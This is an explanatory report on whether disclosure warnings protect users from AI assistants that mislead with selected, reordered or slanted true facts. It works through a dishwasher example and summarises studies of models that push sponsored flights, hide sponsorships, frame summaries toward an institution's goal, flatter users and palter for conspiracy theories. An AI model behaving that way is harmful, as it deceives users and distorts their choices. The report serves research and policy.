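# Disclosure warnings and AI assistants that select evidence strategically

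## The case for warning users and the assumptions behind it

Disclosure warnings are notices that alert people to a possible bias in a source before they rely on it. Doctors, financial advisers and advertisers have long worked under disclosure rules, and lawmakers and companies now attach similar notices to AI assistants, the chatbots and shopping tools that answer questions in ordinary language. An assistant can mislead users without saying anything false, by choosing which true facts to show, in what order and in what words. In this report, strategic selection means choosing true evidence in this way to move someone toward a particular belief or action.

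Suppose a shopper asks the assistant on a retailer's website whether a dishwasher is worth buying. The assistant has found ten true facts about the machine. Four favour buying it: it runs quietly, uses little water, fits a standard gap and has a good warranty. The other six concern breakdowns, slow repairs and similar problems. The retailer has set the assistant to sell, so it mentions only the four favourable facts. A line in small type below the answer reads, "This assistant may be biased."

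The retailer is the sender, which chooses what evidence appears through the assistant. The shopper is the user, who reads that evidence and decides. The example is hypothetical, but real retailers have the means to do this. ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, describes how tools such as Amazon's assistant Rufus combine search and advice, so that one system finds, frames and ranks the options. *When AI disclosure backfires*, a set of research slides on AI-written summaries of customer reviews, compares summaries that are labelled as AI-written and cover both good and bad points with unlabelled ones that cover only the good.

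### How four true facts mislead

Suppose that dishwashers are either sound or poor, and that the shopper starts out thinking the two equally likely. Her probability that the machine is sound before she reads the answer, 50%, is her prior. Her probability afterwards is her posterior. How far a fact should move her depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the fact is if the machine is sound than if it is poor. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

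posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a sound machine does well on each of the ten points two times in three, and a poor machine one time in three, then a favourable fact has a likelihood ratio of 2 and an unfavourable one a ratio of 1/2. The ratios multiply if the ten points are independent given the machine's quality. Four favourable facts alone would then turn even odds that the machine is sound into 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. All ten facts, four favourable and six unfavourable, would give odds of 1 to 4, or 20%.

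The 94% figure would be correct only if the shopper had come across the four facts by chance. She actually observed that an assistant set to sell managed to produce four good points. If it does so whenever it can find four among the ten, it will succeed with about 98% of sound machines and 44% of poor ones. The likelihood ratio of the whole display is therefore only about 2.2, and her posterior should be 69%. Discounting means giving evidence less weight because of how or why someone chose it, and a perfect discount here gives 69%. That is still far from 20%, because the shopper has corrected her trust in the source but does not have the six missing facts.

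### Four kinds of disclosure

The line of small type is one of several notices the retailer could have used, which differ in how much the shopper can learn from them.

| Kind of disclosure | Sample wording | What the shopper still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | "You are chatting with an AI." | Whether the answer is biased at all |
| General warning | "This assistant may be biased and may leave out relevant facts." | Which way the bias runs, and how strong it is |
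| Intent disclosure | "We have set this assistant to sell you this dishwasher, and we profit if you buy it." | How it picked the facts, and what it left out |
| Rule disclosure | "This assistant found four facts in favour and six against. It shows only those in favour." | What the six facts are |

With the rule disclosure, the shopper could get to 20% without reading anything more about dishwashers, because every fact in the example has equal weight. Real facts differ in importance. For example, one of the six might be a fire risk.

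Experiments have tested wordings close to those in the first three rows. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw a banner around the chat with the identity label "you are chatting with an AI chatbot". Another group's banner ended "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Before the chat, that group also saw a card that named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted its instructions and revealed that they included hiding its goal. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave Americans a general warning that language models "may present information in a biased or selective way". They also told some participants which side the model would take, which turns the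 general warning into an intent disclosure.

A "Sponsored" tag on a product is also an intent disclosure, because it indicates who profits. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this kind of tag with a shopping chatbot. Brussels is considering disclosure of paid AI recommendations, according to Rijo's *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (2026). Some disclosures don't fit neatly into one kind. The card in the British experiment described the chatbot's method (facts, data and expert opinions) as well as its aim, so it went some way toward a rule disclosure, but readers couldn't tell from it which facts the chatbot would leave out.

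### The argument for warnings and its premises

Warnings appeal to lawmakers because they are cheap and leave people free to choose. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure rules, gives the example of calorie counts in restaurants. Diners who want to lose weight can use them, and everyone else can order as before. The review finds that disclosure rules typically cover dealings in which one side knows more than the other and their interests diverge. The dishwasher case has both features.

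Another argument for disclosure assumes that people are rational. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah wrote in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) that disclosure would probably be an effective remedy for conflicts of interest if advisers and their clients were perfectly rational and informed. Clients would discount the advice, and advisers who wanted people to listen to them would have a reason to avoid the conflict. To apply to an AI assistant and an ordinary user, this argument needs seven premises.

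1. The user notices the notice and believes it. In the British experiment 97.8% of those who saw the identity label recalled it afterwards. They had to stay on the page with the card for at least ten seconds, however, and the banner never left the screen. Small type under a product answer gets no such help.

2. She learns something new from it. Here the identity label has little to offer most people who use a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had talked to, and 98 to 99% in every group answered that it was an AI, including the group without a label. A sender's interests are less obvious. The 2014 review by Loewenstein and colleagues cites research in which many people took advice from conflicted sources at face value.

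3. She can work out the right discount. To do so she needs a mental model of how the adviser behaves, as Loewenstein and colleagues pointed out in 2011, and people who lack one may simply ignore the notice. The shopper would have to know how often the assistant can find four good points about a bad machine. Medicine has the same difficulty. Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* whom *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* quotes, objected that disclosure leaves people to guess whether a conflict affected what a physician did. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* makes much the same complaint: readers learn that bias is possible and get no guidance on what to do about it.

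4. She applies the discount. According to Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, people correct for a bias only when they look for one, find it, have a theory of its direction and size, and have both the will and the ability to adjust. A general warning helps with the finding and does little for the theory. The record on awareness is mixed in any case. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, in a passage that Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) reprints, reported that in some studies people who knew of a bias removed it completely, while in others they corrected too little, too much or not at all.

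5. The discount makes up for what the sender withheld. In the worked example it does so only in part, and that was with a shopper who knew the assistant's habits and made no mistakes. The 2014 review draws a distinction that matters here. Where outsiders can check the facts, a rule can require the facts themselves, as with side effects on a drug label. Where they cannot, as with a doctor's private opinion that a patient suits a clinical trial, a rule can require only that the adviser reveal the conflict. Breakdown rates are facts of the checkable sort, so the notice on the dishwasher page is a weaker remedy than the case allows.

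6. The sender does not adapt. Human advisers sometimes inflate their bias to offset the discount they expect, which Loewenstein and colleagues call strategic exaggeration, although a smaller group in their experiments held back for fear that clients would see through them. The British experiment ruled out adaptation by design: the server that ran the chatbot never received the information about which notice a participant had seen. A retailer that writes both the notice and the assistant's instructions works under no such restriction.

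7. The loss of trust costs her little when the source is accurate. Suppose all ten facts had been favourable and the assistant had shown four to keep the answer short. The full evidence would then put the odds at 1,024 to 1, and a shopper who dismissed the answer because of the notice would be giving up a very good machine. Loewenstein and colleagues raise the graver case of a sick patient who learns of a doctor's conflict of interest and stays away from doctors altogether.

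The later sections test these premises, and the consequences depend on which ones fail. If a user overlooks the notice or does not know what to do with it, she is roughly as well off as she would be without it. The notice can leave her worse off if the sender responds by exaggerating or if she rejects sound advice.

### Three measures of protection

Researchers who report that a warning protected people may mean different things. The most common measure is how much people's opinions shift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, like Orchinik and Rand, asked people for their views before and after a conversation, mostly on scales from 0 to 100, and counted a smaller shift as protection. By that measure, the intent disclosure in the British experiment and the warnings in the American ones each cut the shift by about half. But the questions were political, with respectable arguments on both sides, as Orchinik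 and Rand acknowledge. A smaller shift on such a question means that the chatbot had less influence, not necessarily that anyone ended up with a better-founded view.

Evaluating a warning requires a measure of accuracy. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, criticise studies of false news that ask only whether people believe the false items. In such a study, an intervention that lowers belief in true and false items alike looks successful, but it can do net harm because true news is far more common. They recommend measuring discernment, usually the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. In strategic selection every item is true, so the natural equivalent is to compare what a user believes after reading the selected facts with what the whole set supports, and to run the same test with an assistant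 that selects fairly. A warning improves discernment if it makes people resist the slanted answer more than the fair one.

More accurate beliefs do not always lead to better decisions. Suppose the shopper will buy the dishwasher if she thinks it at least 60% likely to be sound. Without a discount, her belief rises from 50% to 94% and she buys it. With the perfect discount, her belief rises only to 69%. The shift is less than half as large, and her belief is closer to the 20% that all ten facts support, but she still buys the dishwasher. For another shopper, a drop of two points, from 61% to 59%, would be enough to prevent the purchase.

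People's opinion of an assistant is a poor guide to how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of chatbots that flatter their users, found that detailed warnings changed how people saw the AI but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. With human advisers, disclosure can lower trust in the advice and still make people more likely to follow it. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers recommended one of two prize draws, and some advisers stood to gain if the other person picked the worse one. Of the people advised to pick the worse draw, 52% did so when they knew nothing of the adviser's interest, and 81% did so when the adviser had disclosed it. Those who had read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have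 looked like an accusation. A shopper alone with a chatbot may feel less of that pressure, so the result may not apply to AI, but it is a good reason to record what people choose as well as what they say they trust.

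## How AI assistants select and slant true evidence

The dishwasher assistant told the shopper nothing false but misled her by leaving out six facts. It could also have misled her while showing her all ten facts, by opening with the quiet motor and the warranty and putting the breakdowns in half a sentence at the end.

### What counts as strategic selection

A sender selects evidence strategically when its statements are true, the aim is to lead the user to a particular belief or action, and a different aim would have changed the facts, order or words it chose. To test the last condition, a researcher can change the aim, keep the evidence and the user the same, and compare the answers. This test doesn't require settling whether an AI has intentions of its own, because the aim may belong to the retailer that deploys it.

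Lying and hallucination, in which a model makes a false statement without any aim, both fail the first condition. An honest summary also leaves out facts, but it omits those that matter least to the reader, regardless of which side they support. Strategic selection can work through omission, ordering (putting the favorable facts first) or framing (choosing words that make a fact sound better or worse).

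Omitting facts harms even a perfect reasoner because it deprives her of evidence, but reordering them does not. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, and a product is the same in any order, so a shopper who read all ten facts and weighed them correctly would arrive at 20% no matter where the breakdowns appeared. Ordering and framing affect real readers, who may give more weight to what comes first or sounds better.

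Researchers have tested AI models for lies far more than for selecting or slanting true evidence. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, by the kind of deception they cover. All 50 test for fabrication and nine test for omission. Only three touch on pragmatic distortion, the paper's term for true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication.

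The line between slanting true evidence and communicating honestly is sometimes hard to draw. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), a benchmark for misleading but true summaries, includes an example in which a family is comparing health insurance plans. One of six facts about a plan is that it caps the family's own costs at $8,900 a year. A model asked for a neutral summary called this a "high out-of-pocket limit". When told that the plan's enrolment programme wanted more families to join, the model wrote "just $8,900". Both summaries gave the figure and covered all six facts.

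Whether $8,900 is a lot depends on what other plans charge. The six facts don't include that, so they support neither word, and an honest adviser might have used either. Under the test above, "just" counts as strategic selection because the word changed when the aim changed. It is a mild case, though, because the family can compare the number with other plans and the neutral summary was also slanted. The sales version also included a claim that limits on out-of-network care kept premiums low. No supplied fact supported that claim, so it was an invention and falls outside the definition.

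### Where the aim comes from

The most direct source of an assistant's aim in selecting evidence is the operator, the company that builds a model into its product. Operators write a system prompt, standing instructions that users do not normally see. A sponsor can supply the aim by paying the operator. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google put advertising into its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and that OpenAI began a trial of adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026.

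Training can also produce a slant that nobody asked for, such as sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what agrees with the views they have expressed. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a model has mixed evidence about a supplement for anxiety but tells a hopeful user that the evidence is strong, because training rewarded agreement over accuracy. A model with the same tendency could mention only the favourable trials without saying anything false. An operator cannot disclose this slant by publishing the system prompt, because no instruction in the prompt causes it.

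Operators may not know how strong the slant is even when they caused it. *TourMart* (2026), a paper on travel assistants that earn commission, describes internal rules such as a ban on mentioning high-commission offers first. Outsiders cannot audit these rules, and they can fail unnoticed when a model's behaviour drifts. Companies also run sales experiments, but these count bookings and don't measure whether the assistant found travellers a better trip or steered them to a worse one. The usual disclosure is a short banner on each message, which does not make the text below it any less slanted.

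### The same facts with a different aim

Giannouris and colleagues' benchmark tests the effect of changing only the aim. They wrote 160 scenarios, 20 in each of eight fields: finance, healthcare, education, law, public policy, media, business and the workplace. Each scenario has a person facing a decision and six short facts, three that favour the institution's goal and three that count against it. A language model drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed all 960 and rewrote some. The facts are fictional but count as true within the scenario.

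Each model then wrote two summaries from the same facts in the same shuffled order. The neutral prompt asked for a concise summary to support the decision, using only the facts provided. The goal-conditioned prompt gave the model a role, such as enrolment specialist, and stated the institution's goal, such as higher enrolment. It did not ask the model to hide or soften anything. The study tested twelve model configurations, some of them the same model with and without a reasoning mode.

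Five measures compare the two summaries. Each figure in the table is the score under the goal minus the score under the neutral prompt. A positive number means a shift in the institution's favour or, for specificity, a loss of detail. GPT-5.4 Mini shifted the least overall, and DeepSeek v4 in reasoning mode shifted the most.

| Measure | Score for one summary | Mean of 12 | GPT-5.4 Mini | DeepSeek v4 (reasoning) |
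|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse facts included | 0.006 | −0.004 | 0.002 |
| Emphasis | Text spent on favourable facts minus text spent on adverse facts, divided by the total for both | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.068 |
| Ordering | Over all pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, the share in which the favourable one comes first (a tie counts as half) | 0.106 | 0.035 | 0.171 |
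| Specificity | Share of the numbers in the facts that the summary drops | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| Framing | Average over all mentions of a fact: +1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if neutral, −1 if it works against the goal | 0.202 | 0.146 | 0.305 |

The models seldom dropped facts. They included 99.6% of the adverse facts under the neutral prompt and 98.5% when given the goal. The goal mainly changed the order and wording. Favourable facts came first about 11 percentage points more often, and this effect was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 configurations. Framing shifted significantly for all 12. The average shift was 0.2, equivalent to one mention in five moving one step, such as from neutral to favourable wording. Larger models and reasoning modes were not reliably fairer. The field made more difference. Legal summaries hardly changed for most models, while summaries on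 media, the workplace and finance changed most.

A small language model scored framing, and it agreed with the researchers' own scores in 79 of 100 sampled cases. To check whether people noticed the slant, the researchers asked two annotators to compare the summaries in the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. The annotators, who did not know which summary was which, judged that the goal-conditioned one gave a rosier impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgments on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring ones. The scores therefore reflect a slant that readers can see, though the annotators often did not identify the goal-conditioned summary as misleading even in the highest-scoring pairs.

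A common kind of warning, that an assistant "may leave out relevant facts", fits these results poorly, because about 93% of the goal-conditioned summaries contained all six facts. A user who checked for gaps would usually find none, and might reasonably conclude that the summary was fair. A warning that fitted these summaries would need to cover the order and wording of the facts. It could also suggest that readers list the facts and weigh them afresh, which they can do when the summary includes them all.

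The benchmark made omission unlikely, however, because a model summarising six short facts has little reason to drop any. A shopping assistant with hundreds of customer reviews must drop most of them. Models omitted much more in tests with a commercial setting.

### Sponsored recommendations

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid a commission, but left the decision to them. Given a choice between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Their developers have since released successors to all three. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed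 well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. However, when models brought up a sponsored flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average, mostly because of a few weaker models, and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Because the sponsors were random, a fair assistant would have described the sponsored flight more favorably at most half the time, but Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 95% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the other, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of cases.

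Sponsorship was the fact that models left out most often, and an intent disclosure supplies it. This is a reason for the website to add a "Sponsored" tag itself instead of relying on the model to mention the sponsorship. The tag would not fix a missing price or warm wording. Users also can't infer much from an operator's assurance about its instructions, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when prompted to act only in the customer's interest.

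Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but only 1.0% when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. The assistants had the relevant facts even without the table. The replication also showed that such measurements are fragile. The rate of concealed sponsorship was initially 3%, because the model acting as judge had read reasoning hidden from customers. After a correction, the rate averaged 72% for the open-weight models.

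No human customers took part in either study, unlike the experiment on sponsored book recommendations to real shoppers.

### How far true claims can move people

An AI that can only say true things might not be persuasive enough to need a warning. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In one experiment, GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, and it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against it.

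Another experiment instructed the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories lowered belief about as much as before (11.0 points), but arguing for them now raised it by only 4.6 points. In 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed and often argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory and was 64% as persuasive as when it was free to lie.

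The 64% figure is a rough estimate of what selection alone can do, though it is the closest available. About 6% of the model's claims were still false, down from 23%. The conversations in which the model complied may also have concerned theories that were closer to the truth, and the researchers did not preregister this experiment. Still, in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points. The researchers call the technique paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. They warn that fact-checkers will struggle with it because each claim is accurate when checked on its own. Participants may also struggle. In the first two experiments, in which the AI was allowed to lie, they rated the AI that argued for the theory as no more biased than the one that argued against it.

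The number of factual claims a model makes seems to explain much of this power. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults interacted with models that argued for positions on 707 political issues. The experiments compared eight styles of persuasion, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Prompting the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the styles, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between all the conditions tested.

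When models made more claims, they also made more errors. For an updated version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% under the others. But the errors do not seem to explain the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to fabricate, it made more false claims and became no more persuasive. Accuracy rules may therefore not remove the problem, since a persuader may do just as well with many true claims.

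A correlation between claims and persuasion could have other causes, and a later experiment tested the link more directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models beat elite debaters, even after the debaters had practised against the AI. The models averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it does show that the advantage came from how much the AI could write in the time available.

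The shopper also has more trouble working out how much to discount an assistant's evidence when the assistant can find many facts. With ten facts to choose from, the dishwasher assistant could find four good ones for 44% of poor machines, and the correct posterior probability that the machine was sound was 69%. With twenty, it could find four for 94% of poor machines and nearly all sound ones, so the same four facts should raise her estimate only from 50% to about 52%. She cannot work out which of these cases she is in from a notice that the assistant is biased.

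## What a careful reader can learn from selected evidence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published an argument implying that a rational shopper needs no disclosure warning. Under their assumptions, a seller who may stay silent but may not lie reveals everything, including whatever counts against the product.

### Why silence can be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box. A label may be vague but must be true. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that a box with no label is empty.

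Economists call this result unravelling, because those with the most favourable evidence disclose it first, then those with the next most favourable, and so on. Suppose a laboratory gives every dishwasher a reliability score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Each retailer knows its machine's score and can show the certificate for free.

1. If no retailer showed a score, shoppers would assume the average, 50. Every retailer with a score above 50 would then gain by showing it.
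2. Once those retailers do so, a machine without a certificate must score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average. Retailers with scores between 25 and 50 now gain by showing theirs.
3. Silence then implies an average of 12.5, so retailers above 12.5 show their scores too.
4. The average halves with each round until only a machine that scores 0 has nothing to gain.

These rounds happen in people's reasoning, so the shopper can go through them the first time she meets a seller. Grossman stressed that his buyers need no previous experience with the seller.

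Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he conceals data only if the buyer will then rate the product at least as highly as she would with all the data. A rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if she overrated some products, she would have to underrate others. But the salesman would reveal everything about those others, so no product stays underrated and she can't overrate any either.

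This reasoning would lead the dishwasher shopper to the right answer, 20%, if she knew that the assistant had exactly ten facts and would mention every favourable one. After hearing four good points, she could infer that the other six facts were bad. The earlier figure of 69% assumed that the assistant stops at four good points even if it has more.

Grossman concluded that the law has no reason to require disclosure where it costs nothing, but he told readers to view that conclusion with "extreme caution".

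### Where AI assistants break the conditions

The review *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice* lists eight assumptions behind unravelling and calls them often strong. They include costless disclosure and a single scale of quality on which all buyers agree. For an AI assistant, four conditions matter most:

- The evidence is verifiable, so the sender can withhold it but not fake it.
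- The user knows that the sender has the evidence.
- She knows what the sender wants her to believe.
- She notices silence and reads it as bad news.

Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy". Buyers can also verify a dishwasher's price and warranty, but the wording around them is more like the promise, since nobody can verify that a cost is "just" $8,900. Unravelling therefore does not protect readers against framing, which is how the models that Giannouris and colleagues tested slanted their summaries most.

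Assistants can also make evidence up. The classification of AI deception by Shi and colleagues covers both citing sources that do not exist and citing real ones selectively, and a user who never opens the references cannot tell these apart. If an assistant can invent a good repair record, it no longer has to stay silent when the real record is bad, so the shopper can no longer infer much from the records she sees.

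The sender's aim is obvious on a retailer's own website but much less so in a general chatbot, which may earn a commission from one airline and nothing from another. If a buyer did not know whether the apple seller wanted her to think the box was full or empty, she could not infer from "at least six" that it held exactly six. An intent disclosure solves this problem by stating the direction of the bias, which a general warning leaves out.

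A shopper must notice silence before reading it as bad news. Grossman conceded in a footnote that a buyer sometimes "literally has no idea of what to ask", as with the many possible defects of a house. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist with some customers who don't know that the product could have an adverse effect. The firm is less likely to disclose the effect when a larger share of customers is unaware of the possibility. In experiments, many people who notice a silence are still not sceptical enough about it.

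Fluent answers make gaps harder to see. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings teaches models to sound as if they know, because raters mark down answers such as "I don't know". In its example, a model with no access to shipping records tells a customer that a package should arrive in three to five business days. A missing label on a box is easier to notice than a missing breakdown rate in a fluent paragraph about a dishwasher.

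A user with limited time could not always rely on unravelling, even if she met all four conditions. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable few, and she can infer only that the rest are no better than the worst one he showed her. A user who asks an assistant to condense hundreds of reviews into a paragraph is in the same position, and she has little ground to object that it left things out.

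### Senders who may have nothing to show

Milgrom's proof requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that one could drop this assumption by letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer cannot check, but did not pursue the idea. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, points out that in practice it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete.

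In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers hold back news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot be sure a manager has any news, and a manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for uninformed.

The dishwasher scores show how much this matters. Suppose that a machine has no score with probability p, and that retailers cannot prove that a machine is untested. Retailers show scores above some threshold T and hide those below it. At the threshold, a retailer is indifferent between showing the score and accepting the estimate that shoppers form from silence. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the condition that Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out becomes:

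T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)]

The right-hand side is the average quality of all machines without a certificate. Untested machines average 50, and machines with a hidden score average T/2.

| Chance that a machine has no score | Scores that retailers hide | Chance that silence conceals a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |
| 10% | Below 24 | 68% |
| 1% | Below 9 | 90% |

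When half the machines are untested, a shopper who sees no certificate should estimate the score at 41. Even if she reasons perfectly, her estimate will be 36 points too high for a machine that scores 5, and nine points too low for an untested machine of average quality, whose retailer has hidden nothing.

*Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) points out that senders in Dye's model disclose more as they become more likely to hold evidence, with the full disclosure of Grossman and Milgrom as the limiting case. Disclosure is incomplete even near that limit. If there is a 1% chance that a retailer has no score, retailers can still withhold the scores of the worst 9% of tested machines.

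With an AI assistant, the doubt is far greater than 1% because the shopper does not know whether the retailer keeps breakdown records, whether the assistant can reach them or whether its search returned them. The retailer could also keep repair data out of the assistant's reach, and the assistant could then truthfully report that it had found no problems. The quality-disclosure review describes theoretical work on a similar response, in which firms that must publish their findings collect fewer of them. Its example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects.

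Information from another source can reveal that a sender has been withholding evidence. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered investors who learn bad news independently. If the manager then produces figures showing that things are not as bad as they feared, he must have been holding those figures back. A shopper could try something similar by mentioning breakdowns she has read about and seeing whether the assistant then produces repair statistics. This works only if she has another source and the statistics are better than she feared.

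### One fact chosen from many

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) posed the problem that remains once unravelling fails. A clever arguer wants to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. He must tell the truth but can withhold some of what he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. Yudkowsky asks how much this should change your belief that the box contains a diamond.

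The answer depends on how many facts he had to choose from. Suppose that each fact about a claim is favourable with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false, independently of the others. A fact picked at random then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if it is favourable, which moves a user from a prior of 50% to 60%. A slanted sender sees k facts and shows one, choosing a favourable one whenever it can. It fails only if all k are unfavourable, so the likelihood ratio of a favourable display is:

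(1 − (2/5)^k) ÷ (1 − (3/5)^k)

When k is 2, the ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.31, and the user should move her estimate to 56.8%. When k is 10, the ratio is about 1.006, and she should move it to 50.1%.

A naive user moves to 60% in every case. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a naive belief as the one a receiver would hold if she thought the sender had disclosed every result. A careful user can also be naive. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a reader who carefully processes the evidence she sees, and even follows Bayes' rule, but has no model of how advocates chose it.

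The last two columns of the table give the share of claims that a user would judge correctly if she had to guess true or false. When she sees one fact, she guesses "true" if it is favourable and "false" if it is not. When she sees all k facts, she follows the majority and guesses at random if they tie.

| Facts the sender sees (k) | Naive belief after a favourable fact | Correct belief after a favourable fact | Right guesses from the displayed fact | Right guesses from all k facts |
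|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 60% | 56.8% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 60% | 51.8% | 53.4% | 68.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 50.1% | 50.3% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 60% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 81.4% |

Selection causes both false confidence and lost information. When k is 10, the naive user is 60% sure of claims that are true only 50.1% of the time. A user who knows the selection rule avoids this false confidence completely, because her beliefs match the frequencies, but knowing the rule does almost nothing to recover the lost information. She could judge 73.3% of claims correctly from all ten facts, but she judges only 50.3% correctly from the display. That is barely better than tossing a coin and much worse than the 60% she would get from a single fact picked at random.

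An assistant that has read twenty facts could give better advice than one that has read five, but if it is slanted, the user learns less from it. She would learn much only from an unfavourable display, which would mean that the assistant had found nothing favourable to show. If the assistant had read ten facts, such a display would cut her belief in the claim to 1.7%. But she will almost never see one, because it occurs with only about 0.6% of false claims and 0.01% of true ones.

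Other biases can leave the information intact. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models as advisers that knew the value of a number and wanted the user to settle on a somewhat different one. By default, the models reported the true number plus a constant equal to their bias. If the number is 40 and the bias is 5, for example, the adviser reports 45, and a user who knows the bias can subtract 5 to recover the truth. A precise intent disclosure would fully correct this kind of exaggeration, but no such subtraction can recover the nine facts that a slanted sender did not show.

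The calculation takes the sender's rule as given. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) analyses a sender that can choose its rule and commit to it in advance. Such a sender has further ways to influence a user who knows the method.

### A user who only suspects selection

A general warning gives the user less information than the calculation assumes she has. Suppose that, after reading one, she thinks it 50% likely that the assistant selects from ten facts and 50% likely that it picks a fact at random. If the claim is true, she expects a favourable fact with probability ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.9999, or about 0.80. If it is false, the probability is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.994, or about 0.70. Her likelihood ratio for one favourable fact is therefore about 1.15, and seeing that fact raises her belief in the claim from 50% to 53.4%.

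This response is right given her uncertainty, but her confidence is wrong whichever kind of assistant she has. If the assistant selects evidence, she should be at 50.1%, so she is still somewhat overconfident. If it is fair, she should be at 60%, and the warning has removed about two-thirds of the confidence the fact should have added.

A careful reader can learn more if the assistant keeps showing her facts. Suppose each additional fact comes from a new set of ten, and all of them are favourable.

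| Favourable facts in a row | Naive user's belief in the claim | Warned user's belief in the claim | Warned user's belief that the assistant selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 54.2% | 79.3% |
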